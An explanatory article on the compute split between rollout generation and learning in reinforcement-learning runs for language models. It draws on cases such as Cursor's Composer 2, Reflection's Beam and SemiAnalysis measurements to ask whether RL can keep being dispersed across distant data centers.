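# Whether reinforcement learning for language models will stay generation-heavy enough to run across many sites

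## Why generating and learning can happen in different places

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, use RL after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge fixed body of text. RL improves the model at tasks whose results can be scored, such as solving a math problem or fixing a bug in code.

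Pretraining uses existing text, but an RL run has to make its own training material, because the attempts must come from a current or nearly current version of the model being trained. The run therefore involves both producing attempts and learning from them. Both usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), but the chips used for learning must exchange far more data with one another than those used for producing attempts. This is why one run can use several data centers, sometimes on different continents.

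### One training cycle

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The policy is the model in training with a particular set of weights. The generator is the hardware and software that run the policy on tasks. Each complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning, tool calls and final answer, is a rollout. The learner, which many engineers call the trainer, is the hardware and software that turn scored rollouts into new weights.

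A cycle starts with a prompt, for instance a bug report and the code it concerns. The generator runs the policy on the prompt several times, and the rollouts differ because the policy picks each token partly at random. A talk at AI Engineer (2025) about Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, described two attempts at one task. In the first, Composer read a file and edited it. In the second, it searched the codebase before reading and editing, and only this attempt passed.

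Each rollout then gets a reward. For code, the reward may come from running tests; for work without a clear right answer, a second language model may assign it.

The reward alone is a poor guide, since a success means little on a task that the model nearly always solves. One remedy is a critic, a second model that predicts the eventual reward from a partial rollout and so supplies a standard of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without one. As DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, explains in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the policy, and GRPO takes its baseline from the scores of the group instead. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

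A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. If four of the eight succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

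Some developers leave out the division. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the division gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all the rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. Dropping it removes that bias, but also gives less weight to a rare success on a hard problem, which may be what the model most needs to learn from.

The learner now makes tokens in rollouts with positive advantages more likely and tokens in rollouts with negative advantages less likely. It runs each rollout through the model to compute the probability of every token, then works backward to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change for each weight. GRPO also limits how far a single batch can push the model. It divides a token's probability under the current weights by its probability under the weights that generated the rollout to get a ratio, ρ.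 It then maximizes the smaller of ρ·A and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A, where A is the rollout's advantage and "clip" keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, the objective stops increasing once a token with a positive advantage is 20% more likely than it was when the generator produced it.

Last comes weight synchronization: the learner sends the updated weights to the generator, and the next cycle can begin.

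### How much each part communicates

The learner needs many chips to train a large model. Each chip works on part of the batch and often holds only part of the model. All the chips must combine their gradients before any can start the next update, and chips holding different parts of the model also exchange intermediate results throughout the computation. This work is tightly coupled, meaning that the chips exchange data many times a second over a very fast local network.

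Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how slow training would be without such a network. With the naive method and very slow home internet connections of 60 megabits per second, a model of 671 billion weights would need about eight days for a single exchange of gradients and about 5,000 years for a full pretraining run. A learner can still be spread across sites with a technique called DiLoCo, which lets each site take up to 500 steps between exchanges at a small loss in performance. The loss grows with the number of sites. By Epoch AI's reading of the experiments, going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

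Generators need no such technique. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) describes them as a set of islands, each of which is one machine, or a local group of machines, running one version of the policy. A big model may need fast links inside an island, but separate islands exchange nothing with one another. Each island receives weights and sends out rollouts, along with some record of how the model produced them.

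Generators send out little data but receive a lot. A rollout of 100,000 tokens at four bytes each is 0.4 megabytes, before any accompanying data, while the weights of an 8-billion-weight model take up about 16 gigabytes. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives link speeds of 100 to 800 gigabits per second inside a specialized cluster and 1 to 10 between regions or cloud providers. It reports that sending the 8-billion-weight model takes 1.3 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and 128 seconds at 1. Generating a batch took 45 seconds in the same setup, so on the slow link the generators would spend more time waiting for weights than generating.

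Engineers can shrink that delay by sending less data or sending it fewer times. *TensorHub* (2026) tested a setup with the learner in one data center and the generators in another. When every copy of the generator fetched the weights over the long link, each GPU waited 7.8 seconds. When only the first copy did so and the rest used data already at their site, the wait fell to 2.5 seconds and affected only the first copy's two GPUs.

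### Synchronous and asynchronous RL

In synchronous RL, the generator finishes a whole batch of rollouts, then the learner updates the weights and sends them back before the next batch starts. Every rollout comes from the current policy, which makes the learning on-policy, but each side is idle while the other works.

In asynchronous RL, the generator and the learner both run continuously. The generator produces rollouts with the newest weights it has, and the learner trains on them as they arrive. By the time the learner trains on a rollout, the policy that produced it may be several updates old, and that number of updates is the rollout's staleness.

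The idle time in the synchronous version can be long, because the slowest rollout holds up the whole batch. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates that eight H100 GPUs, which are standard data-center chips, would need about 28 minutes to generate a batch of 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each with a model of 32 billion weights. Hugging Face surveyed 16 open-source libraries for asynchronous RL and found that they had all converged on separate pools of GPUs for generating and for learning.

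The mathematics behind these methods assumes on-policy data, so asynchronous RL gives up some exactness for speed. In practice the rollouts are often two to five updates old, according to Epoch AI. Asynchrony also helps runs spread over several sites, because the generators can keep using the old weights while new ones are in transit. Lambert notes that fully asynchronous training lets developers synchronize weights less often, which makes it easier to use several data centers. Many asynchronous runs still happen at a single site. Prime Intellect ran its INTELLECT-3 model that way, even though the company specializes in decentralized training.

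### Cursor's Composer 2

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) gives the fullest public account of a large RL run spread across sites. It describes how Cursor built Composer 2, a coding model, from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. Cursor pretrained the model further on code, then put it through a large RL run that used GPUs in three regions and ordinary processors (CPUs) in four.

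The CPUs ran the environments, isolated virtual computers in which the model could edit files, run commands and test its work as it would for a real user. Each rollout was a simulated session in Cursor's software and could last about 50 turns. Cursor scored groups of rollouts against one another much as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation. Its researchers had found that when every rollout in a group was equally correct, the division magnified trivial differences in behavior.

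Cursor kept the learner in one cluster. "We can't do a global training cluster," Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for the model, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Generation ran on clusters in the United States and Europe, which Cursor operated with Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms. Cassano said Cursor split the work because very large single clusters are hard to find on the market. Cursor also borrowed GPUs that were serving its previous model, during hours when few customers were using it.

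After every training step, the learner compared its weights with the previous version and uploaded only the differences to cloud storage. These compressed to "a handful of gigabytes" because one RL update changes few weights by enough to register at the precision the generators use. Each generating cluster downloaded the differences and rebuilt the new model exactly, without a direct connection to the learner. Generators could switch to new weights mid-rollout, so later tokens came from a newer policy than earlier ones.

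In the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI said that a training step took 5 to 15 minutes and that shipping the new weights usually took less than a minute. Generation paused for perhaps 30 seconds to load them. Without compression, sending a full copy of the model, about one terabyte, over a hypothetical long-distance link at a steady 10 gigabits per second would take over 13 minutes, most of even a 15-minute step. The compressed update of five gigabytes would take four seconds.

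The published figures vary somewhat. Dzhulgakov spoke of differences about 20 times smaller than the model, which would be about 50 gigabytes, and Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives an average of 20.3 gibibytes (about 22 gigabytes) for a sample setup with a model of similar size. Any of these could be sent over the assumed link well within a step of several minutes, so the variation matters little here.

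Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own test of software engineering, against 44.2% for its predecessor and 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. The scores are good evidence that a dispersed run can produce a strong model. But Cursor reports no matching run at a single site, so they don't show how much was lost by spreading the work out, and Fireworks AI, which sells this kind of service, is not a neutral source. Ruan and colleagues made that comparison on much smaller models, of 4 to 14 billion weights. With generators in up to four regions across North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, their system came within 8.91% of the speed of an ideal single data center.

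Cursor's own need for scattered GPUs has since shrunk. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI on Colossus 2, a computing complex equivalent to a million H100s. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) announced that the deal would give it access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs. Cursor spread the work on Composer 2 across sites because it could not get one big enough cluster, and a developer that owns such a cluster may never do the same.

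### Two conditions

Work is dispersible if distant sites connected by ordinary long-distance links can share it with little loss. RL will stay dispersible only if two conditions hold.

Generation must remain a large share of the work for dispersal to be worthwhile. Let g be the fraction of a run's accelerator time (time on GPUs or similar chips) spent producing rollouts. If only the learner has to stay in one cluster, and all chips are identical and always busy, a run can be 1/(1−g) times the size of that cluster. At g = 0.8 the run can be five times as large as the learner's cluster, but at g = 0.25 it can be only a third larger, which scarcely justifies dispersing it. Epoch AI reports that generation in INTELLECT-2, an earlier decentralized run by Prime Intellect, used four times as much compute as learning, which corresponds to g = 0.8. Although Cassano's own team had just dispersed a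 run, Cassano told Sequoia Capital that heavy generation is largely a "myth" caused by poorly optimized software, and that in theory generation needs only a third as many GPUs as learning, which would make g 0.25.

Training must also work despite delay and modest bandwidth between the generators and the learner. Composer 2 could do this because its updates were small and came minutes apart, and because the learner could use rollouts from slightly old weights. If updates became much larger or more frequent, or if learning worked only with the freshest rollouts, the generators would have to move back beside the learner, no matter how much of the work they did.

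Each development that could pull RL back into a single cluster threatens one of these two conditions. For instance, a critic gives the learner a second large model to train, which reduces generation's share of the compute. When tasks take hours, their rollouts are many updates old by the time they finish.

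## How much of an RL run is generation

Cassano's theoretical value for the generation share g was 0.25, while INTELLECT-2 suggests about 0.8. The same short calculation can produce either number, depending mainly on how efficiently chips generate text and how many rollouts the developer discards.

### From operations to time

A language model produces a token by passing the preceding text through its weights. Each active weight requires about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N active weights needs about 2N operations per token. The learner makes the same forward pass over every token it trains on, then a backward pass to find the gradient. The backward pass takes twice as many operations, as Epoch AI notes, which brings learning to about 6N operations per token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, uses the same 6N rule.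 The rule leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention made up only about 2% of the operations in Beam's pretraining, though its share grows as texts get longer.

If a run generates every token once and learns from it once, generation takes 2N of the 8N operations per token, or a quarter, which is Cassano's figure. It would also take a quarter of the accelerator time only if the generator's chips worked as efficiently as the learner's.

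A GPU can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its memory. The learner receives complete rollouts, so it can process thousands of tokens together and use each weight many times per fetch. The generator can't start on a token until it has picked the one before. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) derives formally that the number of consecutive steps in generation grows in proportion to the length of the output, while the number needed to score a finished rollout doesn't depend on its length. At every step, the generator has to fetch the weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in each rollout. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this reloading as the main limit on generation speed.

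If a model's weights take two bytes each and are all active, a GPU that reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory can read about 1.7 trillion weights a second. When generating a single rollout, it performs two operations with each weight it reads, which uses 0.3% of an arithmetic capacity of 989 trillion operations a second. Generating many rollouts side by side lets the GPU use each weight it reads for all of them, but it would take about 300 rollouts to keep the arithmetic units busy, even if reading the KV caches took no time.

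Many current models make this harder. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them, under 5%, for each token. Different tokens use different weights, so the GPUs must fetch nearly all of them for a large batch. On the same assumptions, the GPUs sharing such a model would need more than 6,000 simultaneous rollouts.

Batches also shrink as rollouts finish. *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed a batch of responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Ninety-nine percent finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took 123 seconds, so for three quarters of the time the GPUs were working on fewer than 1% of the responses.

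Engineers express all this as utilization, the useful operations a chip performs divided by the most it could perform in the same time. Let u_g be the generator's utilization and u_t the learner's. Let k be the number of tokens generated for each token trained on, which is above 1 if the developer discards some rollouts, and let E be the number of times the learner goes over the data. N and the speed of the chips cancel out, leaving

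g = (2k/u_g) / (2k/u_g + 6E/u_t)

With illustrative baseline values of k = 2.5, E = 1, u_g = 0.05 and u_t = 0.30, generation needs 5/0.05 = 100 units of time and learning needs 6/0.30 = 20, so g is 100/120, or 0.83. Such a run could be six times the size of the learner's cluster. Generation would account for only 5/11 of the operations, or 45%, so a claim about its share of "compute" is ambiguous unless it specifies time or operations.

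Only the ratio of the two utilizations affects the result, since the formula simplifies to g = k / (k + 3E·u_g/u_t). The baseline assumes that the learner's chips are six times as efficient as the generator's, which is plausible, but the individual values are rough. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilization of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL as a whole, but its appendix gives an RL range of 0.01 to 0.10.

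The assumed utilization of 0.30 for the learner may be too high. Reflection measured 21% in Beam's pretraining and 7.7% in a later stage that used texts of up to 512,000 tokens. Part of that drop is an artifact, because the 6N rule leaves out attention, which takes a larger share of the computation in long texts. But a learner training on long rollouts could still be well below 0.30, and g would then be lower unless the generator's utilization were also below the assumed 0.05.

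### Timings from synchronous runs

When the same GPUs alternate between generating and learning, generation's share of the clock time is also its share of the GPU time. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this arrangement, generation took up to 73% of each step for Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for 8-billion-weight Qwen3 models on math problems. Generation took 72% of the step (133.6 of 185.3 seconds) for a model that could already reason at length, and 66% for one that started RL straight from pretraining. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%.

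Generation's share of the time depends heavily on output length. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two stages of RL on a model with 8 billion weights and another with 30 billion, 3 billion of them active. In the first stage, when outputs were short, generation took 37% of the smaller model's time and 23% of the larger one's, which spent 41% on learning. In the second stage, the reasoning grew longer, and generation rose to 81% of the step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. The larger model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, with a few reaching the limit of 16,384. So a share as low as Cassano's does occur in practice, but in short-output runs, which developers of reasoning models have largely stopped using.

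Timings from synchronous runs probably overstate g for a dispersed run, because their generation time includes the period when GPUs are partly idle while the last few rollouts finish. Asynchronous RL removes much of that idle time.

### GPUs allotted and GPUs used

An asynchronous run uses separate pools of GPUs for learning and generation, so the simplest estimate of g is the generator's share of the GPUs. Reflection's RL run for Beam lasted about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs and produced over 100 million rollouts. At its largest, it had 1,920 GPUs for the learner and 8,576 for the generator, which gives a generator share of 0.82. The ratio of generator to learner GPUs varied from 3.9 to 5.4 during the run, so the share ranged from 0.80 to 0.84. Smaller projects gave generation a somewhat lower share. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists 8 GPUs for the learner and 16 for the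 generator, a share of 0.67. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 8 machines for the learner and 20 for the generator for a model with 32 billion weights, a share of 0.71.

Counting machines gives a misleading value of g when one pool spends much of its time waiting for the other. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the developers used two machines for learning and seven for generation, which would make g 0.78. But the learner made such poor use of its machines that the developers estimated generation used about 14 times as much compute as learning, which makes g about 0.93.

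The most detailed public evidence on this waiting comes from *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It describes four RL runs on coding tasks with open models and open-source software. Generation was the bottleneck in all four.

One run trained Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model with 235 billion weights, 22 billion of them active, that writes long chains of reasoning. The generator had 192 GPUs and the learner had 64. Because completion times varied widely, the engineers started more rollouts than they needed and dropped those that had failed or were still unfinished when the batch was full. They discarded 60% of the rollouts they started. The learner could process 2.75 rollouts a second, but the generator delivered only 1.95, so the learner spent 30% of its time waiting.

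A run with GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, split 256 GPUs equally between generation and training, and the training GPUs were idle 74% of the time, waiting for rollouts. Many tasks were too easy. On average, all 16 rollouts succeeded on 55% of the problems, which left nothing to learn from those problems. Generation also slowed during training, as tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51 and the model wrote more at each turn.

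The run with the longest rollouts, up to 128,000 tokens, used Qwen3-235B-Instruct on newer GB300 chips. The generator had 24 GPUs throughout, while the learner had 32 at first and 48 later. The learner waited 30% to 60% of the time, partly because of the environments. At 960 simultaneous rollouts, the engineers exceeded their account limits with the company hosting the environments, and some environments took an hour to start.

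The remaining run trained Qwen3-235B-Thinking with 32 GPUs for learning and 64 for generation. Its software paused slow rollouts and resumed them in a later batch, but the learner still waited 60% of the time.

These waiting times allow a rough correction. If the learner has L GPUs and waits for a fraction w of the time, it effectively uses only L(1−w) of them. With G GPUs in the generator, generation's corrected share is G / (G + L(1−w)). The last column of the table gives this share as an illustration, assuming that the generator was always busy and that the learner was working whenever it wasn't waiting. For the GB300 run, the column applies the whole range of waiting times to both learner sizes.

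| Run described by Chen and colleagues | Learner GPUs | Generator GPUs | Share by allotment | Learner waiting | Share by busy time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, extra rollouts dropped | 64 | 192 | 0.75 | 30% | 0.81 |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 0.50 | 74% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct on GB300, early stage | 32 | 24 | 0.43 | 30–60% | 0.52–0.65 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct on GB300, later stages | 48 | 24 | 0.33 | 30–60% | 0.42–0.56 |
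| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, slow rollouts resumed | 32 | 64 | 0.67 | 60% | 0.83 |

The correction matters most for GLM-5. Its learner had half the GPUs but accounted for about a fifth of the busy GPU time. The generator would have needed about 490 GPUs to keep all 128 of the learner's GPUs busy, assuming its output grew in proportion to its GPU count.

Allotted shares describe the hardware a team used, and busy-time shares approximate the division at which neither the generators nor the learner would wait. The two can differ because a learner has a minimum size, set by the GPU memory needed to hold the weights, the gradients and other training data. A small run may already be at that minimum, and then the allotted share is the practical figure. A frontier run is likely to be far above it, so its developers can adjust the pools until both stay busy. Reflection did this with Beam, changing the size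 of the learner and the number of rollouts in progress during the run, and its allotted shares of 0.80 to 0.84 are close to three of the corrected ones. Iso and colleagues ran an asynchronous test with 12 machines generating and 4 learning. Their learner waited 10.4 seconds in a 75-second step, so the correction only moves the share from 0.75 to 0.78.

The GB300 run stands out because its corrected share may be below one half. Chen and colleagues don't give enough detail to explain it. The cause may be a slow, badly tuned learner, which would stay busy longer and so lower g. In the Qwen3 run with 192 generating GPUs, the learner had a utilization of only 10.5%. If k = 2.5 and the corrected share is 0.81, the formula implies a generator utilization of about 2%. Both pools therefore ran at well under half the baseline's efficiency. They fell short by similar factors, so g was almost the same.

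### INTELLECT-2's ratio

An earlier run, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), trained a 32-billion-weight model on math and coding problems, with a central learner and generators that volunteers ran on their own hardware. The paper reports that generation used 4.5 times as many operations as learning on average, which is a share of 0.82. It later rounds the ratio to four, the figure that Epoch AI repeats. Waiting hardly distorts the ratio, because the learner's GPUs were rarely idle. In one of the two main experiments, the learner needed about 22 minutes for each round of training, and enough checked rollouts for the next round were ready in about the same time.

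It is less clear what the ratio counts. If it counts operations performed, then by the 2N and 6N rules the generators produced 13.5 tokens for every token trained on, and the team would have discarded more than nine tenths of its rollouts. The paper doesn't report discarding nearly that many, so the ratio may instead compare the capacity of the hardware used for generation and for training, in which case g was about 0.8. If the ratio does count operations, g in accelerator time was higher than that, because generation uses its chips less efficiently.

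### Discarded rollouts

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all get the same reward, so training on such groups wastes compute. Many developers therefore remove them and keep generating until they have a full batch of useful ones, a method called dynamic sampling. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this requires complete rollouts for the enlarged set of prompts. *Selective Rollout* (2026) likewise notes that in DAPO, a well-known variant of GRPO, dropping groups after generation saves the compute needed to train on them but not the compute used to generate them. Discarding groups raises g because the learner trains on only some of the rollouts that the generator produces.

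How much gets discarded depends on the difficulty of the tasks. If a model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, all G rollouts in a group get the same result with probability

p^G + (1−p)^G

For groups of eight, this is under 1% when p is 0.5 and 66% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. A run made up entirely of such hard or easy tasks would keep a third of its groups, so k would be about 3. With the baseline's other values, g would be 0.86, compared with 0.67 if the developer kept every group.

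Actual runs fall in this range. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports how many of the 2,048 rollouts generated at each step were useful for three sizes of Qwen3 model. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, kept about 34% and lost the rest mostly to groups in which every rollout failed. The larger ones kept 44% to 49%, and more of their losses came from groups in which every rollout succeeded. If discarded rollouts are about as long as the others, k was between 2 and 3. In the GLM-5 run, the problems that the model always solved would alone put k at 2.2.

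Developers also discard rollouts for being slow. The Qwen3 run dropped 60% of its rollouts, which would make k 2.5 if they had used as many tokens on average as the rest. They may have used more, because they tended to be the long ones, or fewer, because they were unfinished. Reflection set deadlines that varied by task, discarded any rollout that missed its deadline, and kept a group only if enough of its rollouts had finished.

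Jaghouar and colleagues welcomed the extra generation because it gave the volunteers' GPUs more to do. They expected generation's share to grow as models took on harder tasks with rarer successes. That may happen, but a high k partly reflects waste. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that are moderately difficult for the current model, and *Selective Rollout* proposes stopping unpromising groups midway. Both save money by reducing generation, so developers have reason to adopt them even though they leave less work to spread across sites.

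### Forward passes on each side

Some of the work in an RL run looks like generation but has to stay with the learner. GRPO's ratio ρ requires the probability each token had when the rollout was generated. The generator could supply these probabilities, but generation and training software often give slightly different numbers for the same weights. Jaghouar and colleagues found their generators' values too unstable to use, so they recomputed the probabilities on the learner's cluster, using the weights from the start of each round.

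This takes another forward pass, at 2N operations per token. Epoch AI counts this pass as inference, which means running a model without training it, and concludes that asynchronous RL shifts even more of the work toward inference. The pass is inference, but it doesn't add to the work that can move to distant sites, because it runs on the learner's hardware with weights the learner has just produced, and the update can't begin without its results. It also processes all the tokens of a rollout together, so it avoids the slowness of generation.

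How the recomputation of probabilities is classified noticeably changes g. In the 185.3-second step that Iso and colleagues timed, recomputing probabilities took 17.9 seconds and training took 31.4. Counting the recomputation as generation would raise g from 0.72 to 0.82. In the baseline, adding the recomputation's 2N to the learner's 6N lowers g from 0.83 to 0.79.

The formula also omits the generator's work of reading input. The generator has to read each tool result before it can continue, and agents that use many tools read a great deal. During much of Beam's run, the generators processed more new input tokens than they produced output tokens, even though they could reuse stored results for over 94% of the input. One cause was that after new weights arrived, the generator had to process a rollout's whole earlier conversation again at its next turn. Any site that has the weights can do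 the work of reading input, so it adds to g. Reflection didn't measure how much time this work took, but input takes less time per token than output because the generator can process many input tokens at once.

### What frontier laboratories have not disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not published the inputs to this calculation for their own RL runs: how many GPUs they use for generation and for learning, the utilization of each pool, or how many rollouts they discard. Denain and Wu write that companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research computing when they went public in January 2026, but Denain and Wu still had to assume utilizations to estimate the cost of individual training runs.

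Suppose, as an illustration, that the generator's utilization could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.20, the full range of Denain and Wu's assumptions for RL. If the baseline's other values hold, g would be between 0.56 and 0.96, and a run would be about 2 to 26 times the size of its learner's cluster. Most public measurements come from small runs on open-source software, where Cassano's complaint about poor optimization applies best. The complaint applies less to Beam, because Reflection tuned its own system for a run of over 10,000 GPUs and still gave generation about 80% of them.

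## What could raise or lower the learner's share

In the formula g = k / (k + 3E·u_g/u_t), faster generation raises u_g, and reusing rollouts raises E. Either one lowers g and gives the learner a larger share of the run. Discarding more rollouts raises k, which has the opposite effect. The illustrative calculations below start from the earlier baseline (k = 2.5, E = 1, u_g = 0.05 and u_t = 0.30), where g is 0.83.

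### Cheaper generation

Generators have usually stored each weight in 16 or 8 bits. With 4 bits per weight, a GPU has much less data to fetch for each token, and it has more memory left for KV caches. The drawback is that coarser rounding widens the mismatch between the generator's and the learner's token probabilities, which distorts GRPO's ratio ρ. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, adjusted its training algorithm to cope with this, according to Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. It then generated rollouts in NVFP4, a 4-bit format for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and got two to three times the throughput of 8-bit or 16-bit formats. Tripling u_g to 0.15 lowers g to 0.63. (This counts operations against the chip's original peak, since the peak is higher for 4-bit arithmetic.)

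Cognition chooses its split of GPUs by making generation and learning take equal time per step. If the generator produces s_roll output tokens per second per GPU, the learner processes s_train tokens per second per GPU, and each output token comes with r tokens of new input such as tool results, the condition works out to

learner GPUs / generator GPUs = (1 + r) · s_roll / s_train

The baseline has one learner GPU for every five that generate, and tripling s_roll makes it three for every five. The formula also includes the learner's work processing tool results, which the baseline omits. If a rollout contains as much tool output as model output, r is 1 and the learner's work doubles. That alone would lower g from 0.83 to 0.71 if s_roll stayed the same. Agents that read a lot also add work for the GPUs that generate.

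Speculative decoding speeds up generation without changing the model's output probabilities. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. If the draft model proposes d tokens and the full model accepts each with probability a, one pass yields (1 − a^(d+1)) / (1 − a) tokens on average. With four proposals and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is 3.4 tokens instead of one. The actual speedup is smaller, because drafting takes time and checking uses arithmetic capacity that a GPU with a full batch may not have to spare. The draft model also has to keep up with a policy that changes at every update. In the step that Iso and colleagues timed, halving the generation time would reduce generation's share of the step from 0.72 to 0.56.

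Speculative decoding helps most near the end of a batch, when a few long rollouts leave the GPUs almost empty. Resuming unfinished rollouts also addresses this problem. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts 512 rollouts when it needs 256, stops as soon as 256 have finished, and saves the rest to continue in the next step with the new weights. On a single machine with eight GPUs and Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion weights, this raised generation throughput by 24% to 44% with GRPO but only 8% to 11% with DAPO. Accuracy was usually about the same and sometimes higher, even though about 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from rollouts begun under an earlier policy.

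A 44% gain in u_g would lower g only to 0.78. Resuming cut-off rollouts would lower g more if the developer would otherwise discard them. If such discarded rollouts made up all the surplus generation in the baseline, resuming them would lower k from 2.5 to 1 and g to 0.67.

Chips built for inference ease the memory limit with faster memory, or with enough memory on the chip to hold the weights. When fetching weights limits speed, doubling the memory bandwidth doubles the rate of generation. If the learner did not speed up as well, g would fall to 0.71. But g is a less useful measure when the two sides use different chips. The learner can't use a chip that only runs models, so the developer loses nothing by putting that chip at another site.

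These gains don't simply multiply, because several of the methods remove the same idle time. Faster generation may also produce rollouts from which the model learns less. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* compares 80 methods, only 12 of which had reported gains in both generation speed and amount of learning. Learners are also getting faster. Cognition sped up its training by a factor of 1.5 with a very fast Nvidia network between machines. If that gain had been entirely on the learner's side, it would raise g from 0.63 back to 0.71.

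### Reusing rollouts

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that developers of language models typically use a rollout for a few gradient steps and then discard it. They could instead make several passes over each batch, or store rollouts in a replay buffer so that the learner can mix old ones with new ones. Four passes would lower g from 0.83 to 0.56, and also making generation three times as fast would lower it to 0.29. A run could then be only 1.4 times the size of the learner's cluster.

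The published experiments support less reuse than that. In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) let old rollouts make up at most half of each batch, so each rollout was used about twice. They gave old rollouts half the normal weight and accepted only those made by the current policy or the one just before it. With Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion weights on up to 128 GPUs, their system processed up to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as other RL systems and reached similar rewards. That figure counts replayed tokens, so it overstates the gain in new experience, but the models also reached a given reward in less time. A simpler method, reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's rollouts, made a 4-billion-weight model learn more slowly and end up worse. Using every rollout twice would put g at 0.71.

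ReFlow also provides a reason unrelated to g for keeping a run in one place. Replay shifts the bottleneck toward the learner, and the balance keeps changing during a run, so the system moves GPUs between generating and learning as needed. With 32 GPUs, a switch took 6 to 9 seconds. GPUs on another continent can't switch to learning this way because they aren't on the learner's local network.

In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, simple replay methods gave no consistent improvement, but prioritizing rollouts by their advantages did. With a 4-billion-weight model and an equal number of trained tokens, average accuracy was 0.75 percentage points higher than without replay, although the model had seen only 86% as many prompts. The learner trained on just 1.29 times as many tokens for the same amount of generation, which would lower g only to about 0.79.

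How much reuse is worthwhile depends on how expensive generation is. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*, a 2026 paper, treats the choice as a trade-off among the cost of new rollouts, the noise that old ones add and the loss of variety when the same ones keep returning. jianyuh (2026), in *RL Experience Replay*, summarizes its mathematics. Let c be the cost of generating a rollout divided by the cost of training on it once. Let x be the number of steps' worth of rollouts in the buffer, and let ρ_b measure how strongly those rollouts are correlated. The best average number of uses per rollout is then

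y = √( c / (ρ_b + 1/x) )

and generation's share of the cost is c / (c + y).

According to this formula, faster generation lowers the number of times it is best to reuse each rollout. In the baseline, c is 5. If the term ρ_b + 1/x is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the best y is about 3.2 and g is 0.61. If generation becomes three times as fast, c falls to 1.7, but the best y also falls, to 1.8, so g is 0.48. Lowering g to 0.29 would take four uses of each rollout even though new ones had become quicker to generate, and a developer would choose that only if old rollouts were nearly as good as new ones.

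The paper's experiments used Qwen2.5-7B on math problems. According to jianyuh, switching from six generating and two learning workers to five and three cut inference compute by up to 40% at equal or better accuracy. The switch lowered the generators' share of the workers from 75% to 63%. If the original split kept both groups busy, the learners used each rollout about 1.8 times under the new split, close to ReFlow's limit.

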